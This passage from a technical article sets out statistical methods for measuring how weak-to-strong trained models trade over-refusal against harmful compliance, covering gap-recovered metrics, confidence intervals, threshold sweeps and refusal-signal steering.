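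The comparison becomes unreliable when the judge's error rates differ between the two models. The student may write longer replies with more caveats, the kind on which the judges in the audit disagreed. If the judge wrongly flags 20% of the student's harmless responses, the student's judged harm rate becomes 27%, slightly above the labeler's 26%, even though the student gives harmful help half as often. Correcting the student's rate with the labeler's *f* doesn't fix this, because it gives 21.25%.

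Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal of this kind in judgments of whether answers were correct. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models with a shared calibration set widened the apparent deficit to 33 points. A different method, with a separate calibration set for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends measuring *h* − *f* for each model and weakening the claim when the value is low or differs between the models.

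This means calibration requires many human labels. In one example from Lee and colleagues, getting an interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 human-labeled responses, however many responses the judge has scored. The labeler, student and ceiling would each need their own set, for a total of about 600 human labels.

False alarms matter most when harm is rare. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a model that never gives harmful help will have a measured harmful compliance rate of 1%. An error of that size could account for the whole gap between 0.11% and 1.12% for Llama-3.1-8B.

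### How many prompts are enough

Even with perfect labels, chance affects the measured rates. If a model errs at a rate *p* on *n* prompts, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At a 10% rate with 450 prompts, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two models on independent samples is 1.4 × √2, or 2.0 points, so the models must differ by about 4 points to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level. A true difference of 4 points would reach significance only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8%, an evaluator needs about 3,200 prompts per model.

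Each measure's sample size counts only the prompts that test it. Of XSTest's 450 questions, the 250 harmless ones test over-refusal and the 200 unsafe ones test harmful compliance. At rates near 10%, two models must differ by about 5.3 points on over-refusal, or 5.9 on harmful compliance, for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Al Hasan and Biswas seem to have divided by the wrong number when calculating their XSTest rates. They give Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate as 4.22%, which is 19 out of all 450 prompts. No whole number of refusals out of the 250 safe prompts produces that figure, and 19 out of 250 would be 7.6%. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, dividing by the 200 unsafe prompts instead of all 450 raises harmful compliance from 12.44% to 28%, close to its rate on OR-Bench.

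The formula understates uncertainty when the rate is near zero. Falcon3-7B gave no harmful help on OR-Bench's 655 toxic prompts, and the audit reports its rate as 0.00% plus or minus 0.00. When a model makes no errors on *n* prompts, the upper 95% limit is about 3/*n*, here 0.46%. Small counts also weaken the earlier comparison in which Qwen-2.5-7B beat Llama-3-8B on both rates, because their harmful compliance rates of 0.16% and 0.30% amount to roughly one and two harmful answers.

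Testing both models on the same prompts makes smaller differences detectable. Suppose the labeler gives harmful help on 45 of 450 harmful prompts and the student on 30. If the results are treated as independent samples, the difference is not statistically significant. But suppose both models fail on 25 of the prompts, the labeler alone fails on 20, and the student alone fails on 5. McNemar's test uses only the prompts where exactly one model fails, because shared failures don't show which model is better. If either model were equally likely to be the one that fails, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time, so this result is strong evidence that the student does better. The test assumes that these prompts are independent, so an evaluator should group rewrites of the same request before testing.

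These calculations apply to one trained labeler and one trained student. Training with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different student. Adding test prompts cannot reduce that variation, so a claim about the training method requires several runs.

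## Computing the recovered gap for two objectives

With gold labels for both harmful and benign requests, the evaluator can measure the over-refusal rate and harmful compliance rate of the labeler, student and ceiling, then calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR) separately for each rate. If the student over-refuses less than the labeler only because it complies with more harmful requests, its PGR is positive for over-refusal and negative for harmful compliance.

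### One value for each kind of error

Burns and colleagues defined PGR for scores such as accuracy, where higher is better. For error rates lower is better, so it helps to write both differences the other way round:

PGR = (labeler's rate − student's rate) / (labeler's rate − ceiling's rate)

Reversing both subtractions gives the same number as the original formula, because the top and bottom of the fraction both change sign. Reversing only one would make an improvement look like a loss. As long as the ceiling beats the labeler, a positive value still means the student improved on its labeler, and 1 still means it matched the ceiling. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the reversed form for squared error in a mathematical study of weak-to-strong training. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui,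 2024) applies PGR to toxicity, where lower is also better, but the value it prints does not follow from its formula.

The formula is applied separately to each error rate and the results are reported as a pair, a method devised for this problem rather than a published metric. If the hypothetical labeler has both error rates at 20% and the ceiling has both at 5%, the shifted student's values are (20 − 10)/15 = 0.67 for over-refusal and (20 − 34.4)/15 = −0.96 for harmful compliance. The table also includes the "very permissive" student from earlier, which has 4% over-refusal and 36% harmful compliance.

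| Student | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | PGR pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 20% | 20% | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Shifted | 10% | 34.4% | (0.67, −0.96) | −0.15 |
| Improved | 10% | 10% | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.67 |
| Improved and shifted | 4% | 20% | (1.07, 0) | 0.53 |
| Very permissive | 4% | 36% | (1.07, −1.07) | 0 |
| Worse frontier | 5% | 60% | (1.00, −2.67) | −0.83 |

Two positive values are good evidence of a better frontier, because no change to the labeler's threshold can reduce both error rates.

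Two values with opposite signs don't show whether a student is on a better or worse frontier than the labeler's. The shifted student is on the labeler's frontier, the very permissive student is on a better one, and the last student is on a worse one, yet all three have a positive value followed by a negative one. Telling them apart requires the labeler's harmful compliance at each student's over-refusal rate.

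Averaging the two values hides even their signs, so the very permissive student gets 0, the same as a copy of the labeler. A student with 12.5% of each error and a student with 0% over-refusal and 25% harmful compliance both average 0.5, although the second gives harmful help twice as often. If a results table has room for only one number, the smaller of the two values is safer than their average, because it is positive only when the student improved on both rates. This rule is also a construction, and its drawback is that it gives the improved and shifted student a 0.

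### How a moved threshold earns a positive PGR

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on harmless and harmful requests, so it doesn't depend on how many requests of each kind the test set contains. But it can rise when the student has only moved its threshold, without improving the trade-off.

Suppose a cautious labeler refuses 40% of harmless requests and complies with 7.6% of harmful ones. Its student has 20% of each error, and the ceiling has 5% of each. Their balanced accuracies are 76.2%, 80% and 95%, so

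PGR = (80 − 76.2) / (95 − 76.2) = 0.20

Under the earlier assumption of two equally wide bell curves, the labeler and student separate harmful from harmless requests equally well, each with a sensitivity (d') of about 1.68. Raising the labeler's threshold until it refuses 20% of harmless requests would also bring its compliance with harmful requests to 20%. A researcher could still report that the student had recovered a fifth of the gap.

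The gain comes from the shape of the curve. Moving from the labeler's threshold to the student's cuts over-refusal by 20 points and adds 12.4 points of harmful compliance, so balanced accuracy rises by half the difference, 3.8 points. On curves of this shape, balanced accuracy peaks where the two error rates are equal, so a student gets a higher PGR just by having a threshold closer to that point than its labeler's. The opposite move makes PGR negative. For example, PGR is −0.25 if the labeler is at 20% on both rates and the student is at 40% over-refusal and 7.6% harmful compliance.

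Ordinary accuracy has the same defect, and the size of the error also depends on the test set. These are the original three models again:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Labeler's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.2% | 80% | 95% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 76.2% | 80% | 95% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 89.2% | 80% | 95% | −1.57 |

The true improvement in the frontier is zero in every row.

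The pair for this student is (0.57, −4.77), and the opposite signs are a warning. Its simple average is −2.10, while balanced accuracy gave +0.20 for the same three models. The two disagree because the PGR for balanced accuracy is also an average of the pair, but a weighted one. Each value counts in proportion to the gap between labeler and ceiling on that rate:

(35 × 0.57 + 2.6 × (−4.77)) / (35 + 2.6) = 0.20

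Over-refusal therefore counts more than 13 times as much as harmful compliance only because this labeler had more room to improve on over-refusal, not because anyone chose that weight. A developer who considers one harmful answer as bad as ten needless refusals should weight the error rates accordingly before calculating any ratio.

A partial remedy is to first use the validation set to choose the labeler's best threshold. Here the labeler's balanced accuracy would rise to 80%, and the student's PGR would fall to 0. Evaluators who have a score for every request can also compute PGR along the models' whole curves.

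Accuracy equals balanced accuracy on Burns and colleagues' balanced language tests, so the same effect can occur in their PGRs. The researchers also roughly balanced the classes in the datasets, which probably kept most labelers' thresholds near the middle. Nothing similar keeps the threshold near the middle for a safety classifier that learned mainly from harmful prompts.

### When the labeler is close to the ceiling

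PGR divides by the gap between labeler and ceiling, so it becomes very large when that gap is small. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on preferences for helpfulness or harmlessness, using small Llama and Qwen models to label the data for larger ones. They report the student's raw accuracy gain beside its PGR. Three of their results, all for students trained on the weak labels with no special method, show why both measures are necessary.

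| Models and dataset | Gap between labeler and ceiling | Student's gain over labeler | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 5.31 points | 1.71 points | 0.32 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 2.37 points | 1.74 points | 0.73 |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 0.26 points | 0.45 points | 1.73 |

The two Llama students gained almost the same amount, but one had more than twice the PGR of the other. The Qwen student gained the least and had the highest PGR. In another Qwen setting, the gap was 0.08 points, or about one pair in a test set of 1,222, and some PGRs exceeded 1,000%.

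PGR can also fall while the student gets better. In simulations by Dong and colleagues, it could drop as the labeler trained on more gold examples. Their theory predicts that the student then makes smaller errors from label noise, but the labeler improves too. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) found that differences in PGR between labelers gave no meaningful insight, and they reported test accuracy for their main experiments.

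Small gaps are especially likely for harmful compliance, because many models rarely comply with harmful requests. If a labeler and ceiling had the OR-Bench rates of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the gap between them would be about one harmful answer. A student with no harmful answers would have a PGR of 2, and a student with five would have a PGR of −3.

The gap can also be negative. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) call PGR invalid when the labeler outscores the ceiling, and omit it in those cases. On a test of commonsense morality, their Mistral-7B labeler reached 89.4%, while Llama3-8B trained on gold labels reached only 86.5%. A student that scored 85%, worse than both, would have had a PGR of about +1.5.

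An overcautious labeler can easily cause this problem for one of the two error rates. If the cautious labeler from the last example lowered its threshold until it refused 60% of harmless requests, it would comply with only about 2.6% of harmful ones, compared with the ceiling's 5%. The student, at 20%, complies with far more harmful requests than either, yet its PGR for harmful compliance would be above +7. A labeler that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero, which no ceiling can improve on.

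Raw gains avoid both problems because they don't need a ceiling and they have the right signs. For error rates, the raw gain is the labeler's rate minus the student's, so the student in the last example has a gain of +40 points on over-refusal and −17.4 points on harmful compliance.

### The ceiling has a trade-off too

A ceiling model has its own threshold, which depends partly on its gold training data. Bai and colleagues tried eleven mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, ranging from only helpfulness to only harmlessness, and each would produce a different ceiling. The choice of mixture may matter less for a very capable student, since larger models were less sensitive to it.

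Suppose three ceilings separate harmful from harmless requests equally well but differ in how readily they refuse. The labeler is again at 20% on both rates, and the improved student is at 10% on both. The student's recovered gap is different against each ceiling.

| Ceiling | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Improved student's PGR pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 16.8% | (0.53, 3.1) |
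| Balanced | 5% | 5% | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Strict | 16.8% | 1% | (3.1, 0.53) |

Against the lenient ceiling, the student seems to have recovered half the gap on over-refusal and three times the gap on harm. The strict ceiling reverses this. A single PGR on balanced accuracy also depends on the ceiling. It is 0.67 with the balanced ceiling and 0.90 with the lenient or strict one.

Training a separate ceiling model for each objective doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared models trained on helpful, harmless and mixed preferences. The model trained on harmlessness scored higher than the one trained on helpfulness on adversarial tests of helpfulness, including precise instruction-following and factuality. The score of a model trained on one objective may therefore be a poor estimate of the best the strong model can do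 on that objective.

The source of the gold labels also matters. In one of Le and colleagues' experiments, a Llama student trained on weak labels for Anthropic's harmlessness data scored 92.72% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 90.75% for its labeler. Training the same strong model on gold labels from three different datasets gives three possible ceilings. Le and colleagues publish the accuracies, and the PGRs can be computed from them using the formula.

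| Gold labels that the ceiling trained on | Ceiling's accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF | Student's PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 92.64% | 1.04 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.28% | −1.34 |
| RAIL | 96.48% | 0.34 |

The student gains 1.97 points in every row. It recovers the whole gap to the first ceiling but only one third of the gap to the third ceiling. The value for the second ceiling is meaningless because that ceiling scored below the labeler, even though it was trained on gold labels from the same dataset as the test.

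Comparing ceilings can also show why a student falls short. Le and colleagues did this for students tested on datasets other than the one they were trained on. On average, students trained directly on weak labels scored 6.37 points below a ceiling trained on gold labels from the test dataset. The strong model trained on gold labels from the student's own dataset scored 5.22 points below that ceiling, so only the remaining 1.15 points came from the weak labels. An evaluator with only the first ceiling might have attributed the whole shortfall to the labeler.

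The main ceiling should use the same requests and training procedure as the student. When Burns and colleagues gave their reward-modeling students an extra round of training on the text of the replies, without the preferences, they gave the ceiling the same extra round. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Dong and colleagues instead train their ceiling on the labeler's gold examples as well as the student's examples with gold labels, so part of their gap reflects extra data.

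Training two or three more ceilings, with different proportions of harmless and harmful requests in their gold data, would show how much the result depends on the mixture. If the student's PGR for harmful compliance ranges from 0.5 to 3 across them, the evaluator should report that range rather than a single value.

Another useful reference is the strong model trained only on the labeler's gold examples. Dong and colleagues divide its error by the student's to get the outperforming ratio. A ratio below 1 means the developer would have done better using only the gold examples. A safety trade-off also needs a separate ratio for each error rate. If the strong model reached 8% over-refusal and 12% harmful compliance from gold examples alone, its ratios against the improved student would be 0.8 and 1.2. The weak labels would have reduced harmful compliance but increased over-refusal.

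### How uncertain the ratio is

All three rates in a PGR come from samples, so the ratio needs its own confidence interval. Suppose each model responds to 450 harmful prompts, and the labeler complies with 20%, the student with 10% and the ceiling with 5%. The PGR is 0.67. If the three samples are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.89, so an evaluator could not rule out that the student had recovered only half the gap.

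This interval comes from Fieller's method, which Franz (2007) recommends in *Ratios* for dividing one noisy measurement by another. The method tests each possible value of the ratio instead of estimating the ratio's spread directly. For example, if the true PGR were 0.5, the student's gain should equal half the gap between labeler and ceiling, apart from sampling error. The interval contains every value that passes this test.

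The method gives a finite interval only if the gap differs significantly from zero. With 450 prompts, the cautious labeler's gap on harmful compliance, from 7.6% to 5%, is too small to meet that condition, at 2.6 points with a standard error of 1.6. For the student at 20%, the PGR was −4.77, but the 95% confidence set includes every value below about −1.6 and every value above about 25. The set includes large positive values because the ceiling's true rate of harmful compliance might be higher than the labeler's. The raw gain of −12.4 points still shows that the student gives more harmful help than its labeler.

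A simpler method is the bootstrap. The evaluator repeatedly draws a random sample of test prompts, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the PGR each time, for thousands of draws. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw should use the same prompts for the labeler, student and ceiling, because a prompt that is hard for one tends to be hard for the others. The evaluator should draw harmless and harmful prompts separately and keep rewrites of the same request together.

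The ordinary bootstrap has trouble with small gaps because it always produces a finite interval, even when the data can't support one. Franz found it accurate when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of the denominator itself. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) proves that the bootstrap remains valid in very large samples even as the denominator shrinks toward zero, while the common delta method, which approximates the ratio with a straight line, can fail. But a safety test with a few hundred prompts is not a very large sample, so Franz's limit is the better guide.

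It also provides a sensible minimum gap. An evaluator could report PGR for an error rate only when the gap between labeler and ceiling is at least three times its standard error, and otherwise report only the raw gain. This use of Franz's limit is a proposal, not an established rule for weak-to-strong studies. The 15-point gap easily meets this threshold with 450 prompts. The 2.6-point gap would need about 1,570 harmful prompts per model to meet it.

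To cover variation between training runs as well, the evaluator should train all three models several times and resample whole runs along with prompts. Le and colleagues used three seeds, which is typical but too few for a reliable bootstrap. Franz found that even his preferred bootstrap method gave slightly too narrow intervals with fewer than 15 observations. With three runs, reporting all three pairs is more honest than reporting a bootstrap interval.

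Averaging the PGRs from separate runs is risky because one run with a tiny gap can dominate the result. If a student gains one point in each of three runs, and the gaps are 2, 1.5 and 0.1 points, the PGRs are 0.5, 0.67 and 10, which average 3.7. Dividing the average gain by the average gap instead gives 0.83. Burns and colleagues took the median PGR across their language tasks, which also limits the influence of one extreme ratio.

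## Sweeping the refusal threshold to trace each model's frontier

When a student's two recovered gaps have opposite signs, the evaluator needs the labeler's harmful compliance at the student's over-refusal rate, which a threshold sweep provides. The evaluator scores every test prompt by how close the model is to refusing it, then tries a series of cut-offs and records both error rates at each. This gives many operating points without retraining the model.

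### From scores to a curve

A harm classifier is the easiest model to sweep because it already outputs a score for each request. A reward model scores replies, so the evaluator can write a refusal and a helpful answer for each prompt and subtract the answer's score from the refusal's. A cut-off of zero selects whichever reply the reward model scores higher, while a higher cut-off selects the refusal only if it outscores the answer by that margin.

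Suppose a model scores five harmful prompts at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and five harmless ones at 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. It refuses every prompt that scores above the cut-off, and any answer to a harmful prompt counts as harmful help.

| Cut-off | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.55 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.45 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.35 | 40% | 20% |
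| 0.25 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% |

Only the cut-offs 0.65 and 0.25 give points that no other cut-off beats. At 0.35 the model refuses the same two harmless prompts as at 0.25, but it answers one harmful prompt that it refuses at 0.25.

A program sorts the scores and puts a cut-off between each neighboring pair and one beyond each end, so ten different scores give eleven operating points. If a harmful and a harmless prompt both score 0.5, no cut-off can separate them, but a program that plots a point after each prompt may plot one that the model can't reach. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* avoids this by counting all examples with the same score before plotting the next point.

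The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so a model doesn't need well-calibrated probabilities. Squaring all ten scores, for example, would change every cut-off but not the curve. Rounding, however, can distort the curve by creating ties. A student trained on plain "refuse" and "answer" labels may score most prompts near 0 or 1, and many of those scores would become identical if saved to only two decimals.

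The usual summary of the curve is the area under it, with over-refusal on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful prompts refused on the vertical axis. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The example has 25 harmful-harmless pairs. The harmful prompts at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each outscore all five harmless ones, and those at 0.4 and 0.3 each outscore three, so the area is 21/25, or 0.84. A model that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and one that scores every harmful prompt above every harmless one gets 1. An evaluator who tried only the cut-offs 0.65, 0.35 and 0.25 and joined the points with straight lines would overestimate the area as 0.88.

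Moving the threshold doesn't change the area, so a PGR computed from areas can't reward a student for a shift. On the earlier assumption of two equally wide bell curves, the hypothetical labeler with 20% of each error has an area of 0.883 and the ceiling has 0.990. These are the three students whose PGR pairs all had a positive value followed by a negative one:

| Student | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Area | PGR from areas |
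|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 10% | 34.4% | 0.883 | 0 |
| Very permissive | 4% | 36% | 0.932 | 0.46 |
| Worse frontier | 5% | 60% | 0.837 | −0.43 |

The area also includes cut-offs that nobody would use, such as one that refuses 90% of harmless requests, and two different curves can have the same area. Another model might rank four harmful prompts at the top, then four harmless ones, then the last harmful prompt and the last harmless one. Its area is also 21/25. With no over-refusal, it answers only 20% of the harmful prompts, half as many as the first model. But to refuse every harmful prompt, it must also refuse 80% of the harmless ones, instead of 40%. A developer who will tolerate only 5% over-refusal should look at the low over-refusal end of the curve, or compute the area over that part alone.

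### Filling the gaps by choosing at random

A developer who wants an operating point between those of two cut-offs can choose between the cut-offs at random for each request. In the ten-prompt example, using a coin toss to choose between 0.65 and 0.25 gives 20% over-refusal and 20% harmful compliance on average. No single cut-off does as well, since 0.55 has the same over-refusal but twice the harmful compliance.

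Scott, Niranjan and Prager (1998), in *Realisable Classifiers*, proved that random choice between two classifiers can reach any point on the straight line between their operating points. For a target over-refusal rate, the probability of using the stricter cut-off is

(target − over-refusal at the lenient cut-off) / (over-refusal at the strict cut-off − over-refusal at the lenient cut-off)

A target of 10% requires using the strict cut-off for a quarter of the requests, since (10 − 0)/(40 − 0) = 1/4. Harmful compliance is then three quarters of 40%, or 30%.

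Joining the outermost points in this way gives the convex hull, the best curve available from a given set of cut-offs. In the example, this raises the area from 0.84 to 0.92. The evaluator has to plot every model the same way, because comparing the student's hull with the labeler's raw steps would credit the student with an improvement that came from the plotting.

If a deployed chatbot used the coin toss, users could get around refusals by resending a prompt. The harmful prompt that scores 0.4 gets an answer whenever the lenient cut-off comes up, so a user who sends it five times has a 97% chance of at least one answer. The developer could toss once for each prompt and reuse the result when the prompt is repeated, though a reworded prompt might still get a new toss.

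### Scoring a model that writes answers

A chatbot produces text, not a harmfulness score. The most direct substitute is the chatbot's refusal rate when asked the same question many times.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts across the runs. One request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Its refusal score is 0.15 if only outright refusals count and 0.60 if partial answers count too, so a prompt's rank can depend on how partial answers are counted.

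Most requests got the same verdict all 20 times, usually a refusal, so their scores tie and a sweep can't rank them. Raising the temperature breaks some ties. For Llama 3.1 8B, five runs disagreed on 5.1% of the requests at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. A higher temperature also changes the behavior under test, so the labeler, student and ceiling should all run at the same temperature.

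The prompts whose verdicts do vary may not be the ones an evaluator cares most about. Larsen classed a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same verdict, and found that 89.3% of the copyright requests were unstable but none of the self-harm requests were. A sweep on such a test set would mostly measure how the model handles song lyrics and book passages, which is another reason to report copyright separately.

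Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at temperature 0 and ten when pooling temperatures. That is enough to tell whether a model usually refuses a prompt, but sweeping the threshold requires an estimate of how often it refuses. For a prompt that the model refuses half the time, this estimate has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten replies and 5 points with 100. These errors put some prompts in the wrong order and tend to make the frontier look worse than it is. If the student gets more replies per prompt than its labeler, part of its apparent advantage may come from the extra sampling.

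The curve from repeated sampling also differs somewhat from what users experience. Suppose the ten scores in the example are refusal probabilities. A user who asks each question once faces an over-refusal rate of 29%, the average of the five harmless scores, and a harmful compliance rate of 38%, which is 100% minus the average of the harmful scores. Choosing at random between the two best cut-offs would reduce harmful compliance to 11% at the same over-refusal rate. The model's everyday operating point can therefore lie well inside its frontier, so the evaluator should plot it separately.

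A quicker method looks only at how the reply would begin. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, used this score:

refusal score = log(probability of a refusal opening) − log(probability of any other opening)

Refusal openings include words such as "Sorry" and "I". If they have 80% of the probability, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. At 50% it is 0, and at 20% it is −1.39. The score takes one calculation, so there is no need to generate dozens of replies. Exact ties between scores are rare.

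But "I" can also begin "I'd be happy to help", and some replies refuse only in the second sentence. A list of openings that catches the labeler's refusals may miss the student's if they are worded differently, which would make the student's frontier look worse. Evaluators should check the score against full replies from each model before relying on it.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained a model so that its refusal rate could be adjusted afterwards. They put one special marker in front of every refusal in the training data and another in front of every answer. The trained model predicts a marker before it writes anything, and the score is the probability of the refusal marker. If the score exceeds the developer's chosen cut-off, the program inserts the refusal marker and a refusal usually follows. By sweeping the cut-off on a version of Llama 3 8B, they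 traced a curve of correct against mistaken refusals. They suggest that a developer could then pick the cut-off that meets a set rate of mistaken refusals.

Safety is only one of five reasons for refusal in their data, so that curve is not a safety frontier. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low cut-off, the model corrects the author to H. G. Wells, and with a high one it replies that Orwell wrote it in 1952. To use the method for a weak-to-strong comparison, an evaluator would need harmful requests and would have to train the labeler, student and ceiling with the same markers.

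### Varying an internal refusal signal

Researchers can also move a model's operating point by changing its internal activity. They measure the average difference between its activity on requests that call for refusal and its activity on ordinary ones, then strengthen or weaken that difference while the model writes. In a sweep, the evaluator varies this strength instead of a cut-off and runs the whole test set at each value.

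In 2024 Wang and colleagues used such a signal to reduce false refusals. One coefficient controlled how much their change also affected the signal for justified refusals. When they asked Llama 2 7B how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, it refused at the most cautious setting, answered with a warning about the fish's health at an intermediate one, and gave plain instructions at a more permissive one. These are the rates for the original model and the coefficient's two extreme settings, with over-refusal measured on the hard subset of OR-Bench.

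| Setting | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.2% | 2.3% |
| Most cautious setting | 34.4% | 3.1% |
| Most permissive setting | 0% | 46.1% |

The first step appears to add only one harmful answer among 128 prompts, but when Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the WildGuard classifier, harmful compliance rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, or about five more answers. The last step clearly trades more harmful compliance for fewer false refusals. The trade-off also varied by model. In Llama 2 13B, harmful compliance stayed low while false refusals fell substantially, but harmful compliance climbed faster in the other three models they swept.

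Strengthening a refusal signal has the opposite effect. In *OPIUM* (2026), a standard version of the method cut harmful compliance in Qwen2.5-7B from 32.50% to 14.06%, but it also cut the share of harmless requests that got a full answer from 56.29% to 38.36%.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether different kinds of refusal provide different ways to adjust how often a model refuses. They derived 11 signals, some from refusals of dangerous requests and others from cases such as questions too vague to answer, and strengthened each one in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. At high strength, every signal had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. These are the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B with a general safety signal.

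| Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% | 70 points |
| 30 | 97% | 59% | 38 points |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 1 point |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

From strength 10 to 30, Gemma refused 2 more harmful prompts out of 100 and 34 more harmless ones. Beyond strength 60, almost no trade-off remained. Llama 3 8B followed a similar pattern over a different range of strengths. The gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts was 18 points with no steering and 27 points at strength 1, but there was no gap by strength 2.5. Both models separated harmful from harmless prompts best at intermediate strengths.

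Joad and colleagues assembled the test set so that the unsteered Gemma model refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. At strength 10, the gentlest setting, over-refusal fell from 50% to 25%. It is odd for a refusal signal to reduce needless refusals. One explanation is that half of the prompts were selected because the model had got them wrong, and any small disturbance will turn some near misses into correct decisions. Another possibility is that a little steering changes the model's sensitivity as well as its threshold. Either way, these rates describe a deliberately difficult set, not ordinary traffic.

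The finding that all 11 signals work as one dial is also weaker than it appears, because a model that refuses everything ends up at the same operating point whichever signal drove it there. At strength 30, two signals each brought Gemma to 98% refusal of harmful prompts, but over-refusal was 66% with the signal from requests for help with crimes and 82% with the one from requests for professional advice. Joad and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the curves can still be told apart at moderate strength. They also count refusals rather than harmful help, so their study gives only an upper limit on harmful compliance.

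### What makes a sweep fair

The evaluator should use the same method to adjust how readily the labeler, student and ceiling refuse. If the labeler's curve comes from classifier scores and the student's from an internal signal, a difference between the curves may come from the method. System prompts can also adjust refusal, but each prompt gives only one setting.

The same setting can affect models differently. Joad and colleagues needed a strength of 100 to make Gemma refuse nearly everything, but only 15 for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. Likewise, a cut-off of 0.5 can be strict for a labeler and lenient for its student. The evaluator should therefore compare models at settings that give them the same over-refusal rate.

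All three models also need the same prompts, the same judge and the same number of replies. When the judge returns no verdict on an answer, *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops both that answer and its match from the comparison. Otherwise one model might be scored without its hardest prompts because the judge failed on them.

Cut-offs should come from the validation set. On the ten test prompts, a cut-off of 0.25 catches every harmful request, but only because the lowest harmful score is 0.3. A new harmful prompt that scored 0.2 would get through. Choosing the best of many cut-offs on the test set favors lucky ones, and the convex hull can make this worse because it keeps only the outermost points. In a test on thyroid patients, Scott and colleagues guarded against this by drawing the hull on 1,700 cases and confirming it on 1,700 others.

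For a weak-to-strong comparison, the procedure could be as follows.

1. On the validation prompts, find the setting at which each model refuses 10% of harmless requests.
2. Freeze the three settings.
3. Measure both error rates on the test prompts.
4. Repeat at other over-refusal rates, such as 2%, 5% and 20%.

The test rates won't be exactly 10%. With 250 harmless prompts in each set, each rate has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the evaluator should report each model's measured over-refusal along with its harmful compliance.

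An internal signal also needs to come from data outside the test benchmark. Wang and colleagues derived theirs partly from the hard subset of OR-Bench. Llama 2 7B's compliance rose from 14.8% to 65.6% on other prompts from that subset, but only from 59% to 65% on OKTest, a different set of harmless questions. A student whose signal fits the test benchmark that closely would appear to have a much better frontier than it has on other benchmarks.

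Strong steering can also damage the replies. When Wang and colleagues added a refusal signal to Llama 2 7B, its scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell. An evaluator should read some replies at every steering strength and discard settings where the replies no longer make sense.

### Why a scatter of models is not a frontier

Al Hasan and Biswas had each of their 21 models always choose the most probable next word, so each model has one operating point per benchmark. The two errors may still trade off within a model even though they aren't correlated across models.

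Three hypothetical models separate harmful from harmless requests poorly, fairly well and very well, with sensitivities of 1, 2 and 3. If each model's threshold is set where its two error rates are equal, those rates are about 31%, 16% and 7%. The model that refuses harmless requests most often also complies with harmful ones most often, so the correlation between the two error rates across the models is +1. Yet raising any one model's threshold would reduce its over-refusal and increase its harmful compliance. If the thresholds differed too, the correlation could take almost any value, including the −0.03 that Al Hasan and Biswas found.

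Their "Pareto frontier" also combines different models. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B has much less over-refusal than Falcon3-7B but slightly more harmful compliance. By a theorem of Scott and colleagues, a developer who chose between the two models at random could reach any point on the line between them. The line therefore fairly represents the trade-offs available from the pair, but not from either model alone, because there may be no threshold at which Qwen reaches Falcon's operating point.

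The same goes for a series of models that a developer has retrained with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, since each point comes from a different model. It also goes for a weak-to-strong study that publishes only one point each for the labeler, the student and the ceiling.

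## Telling a better frontier from a moved threshold

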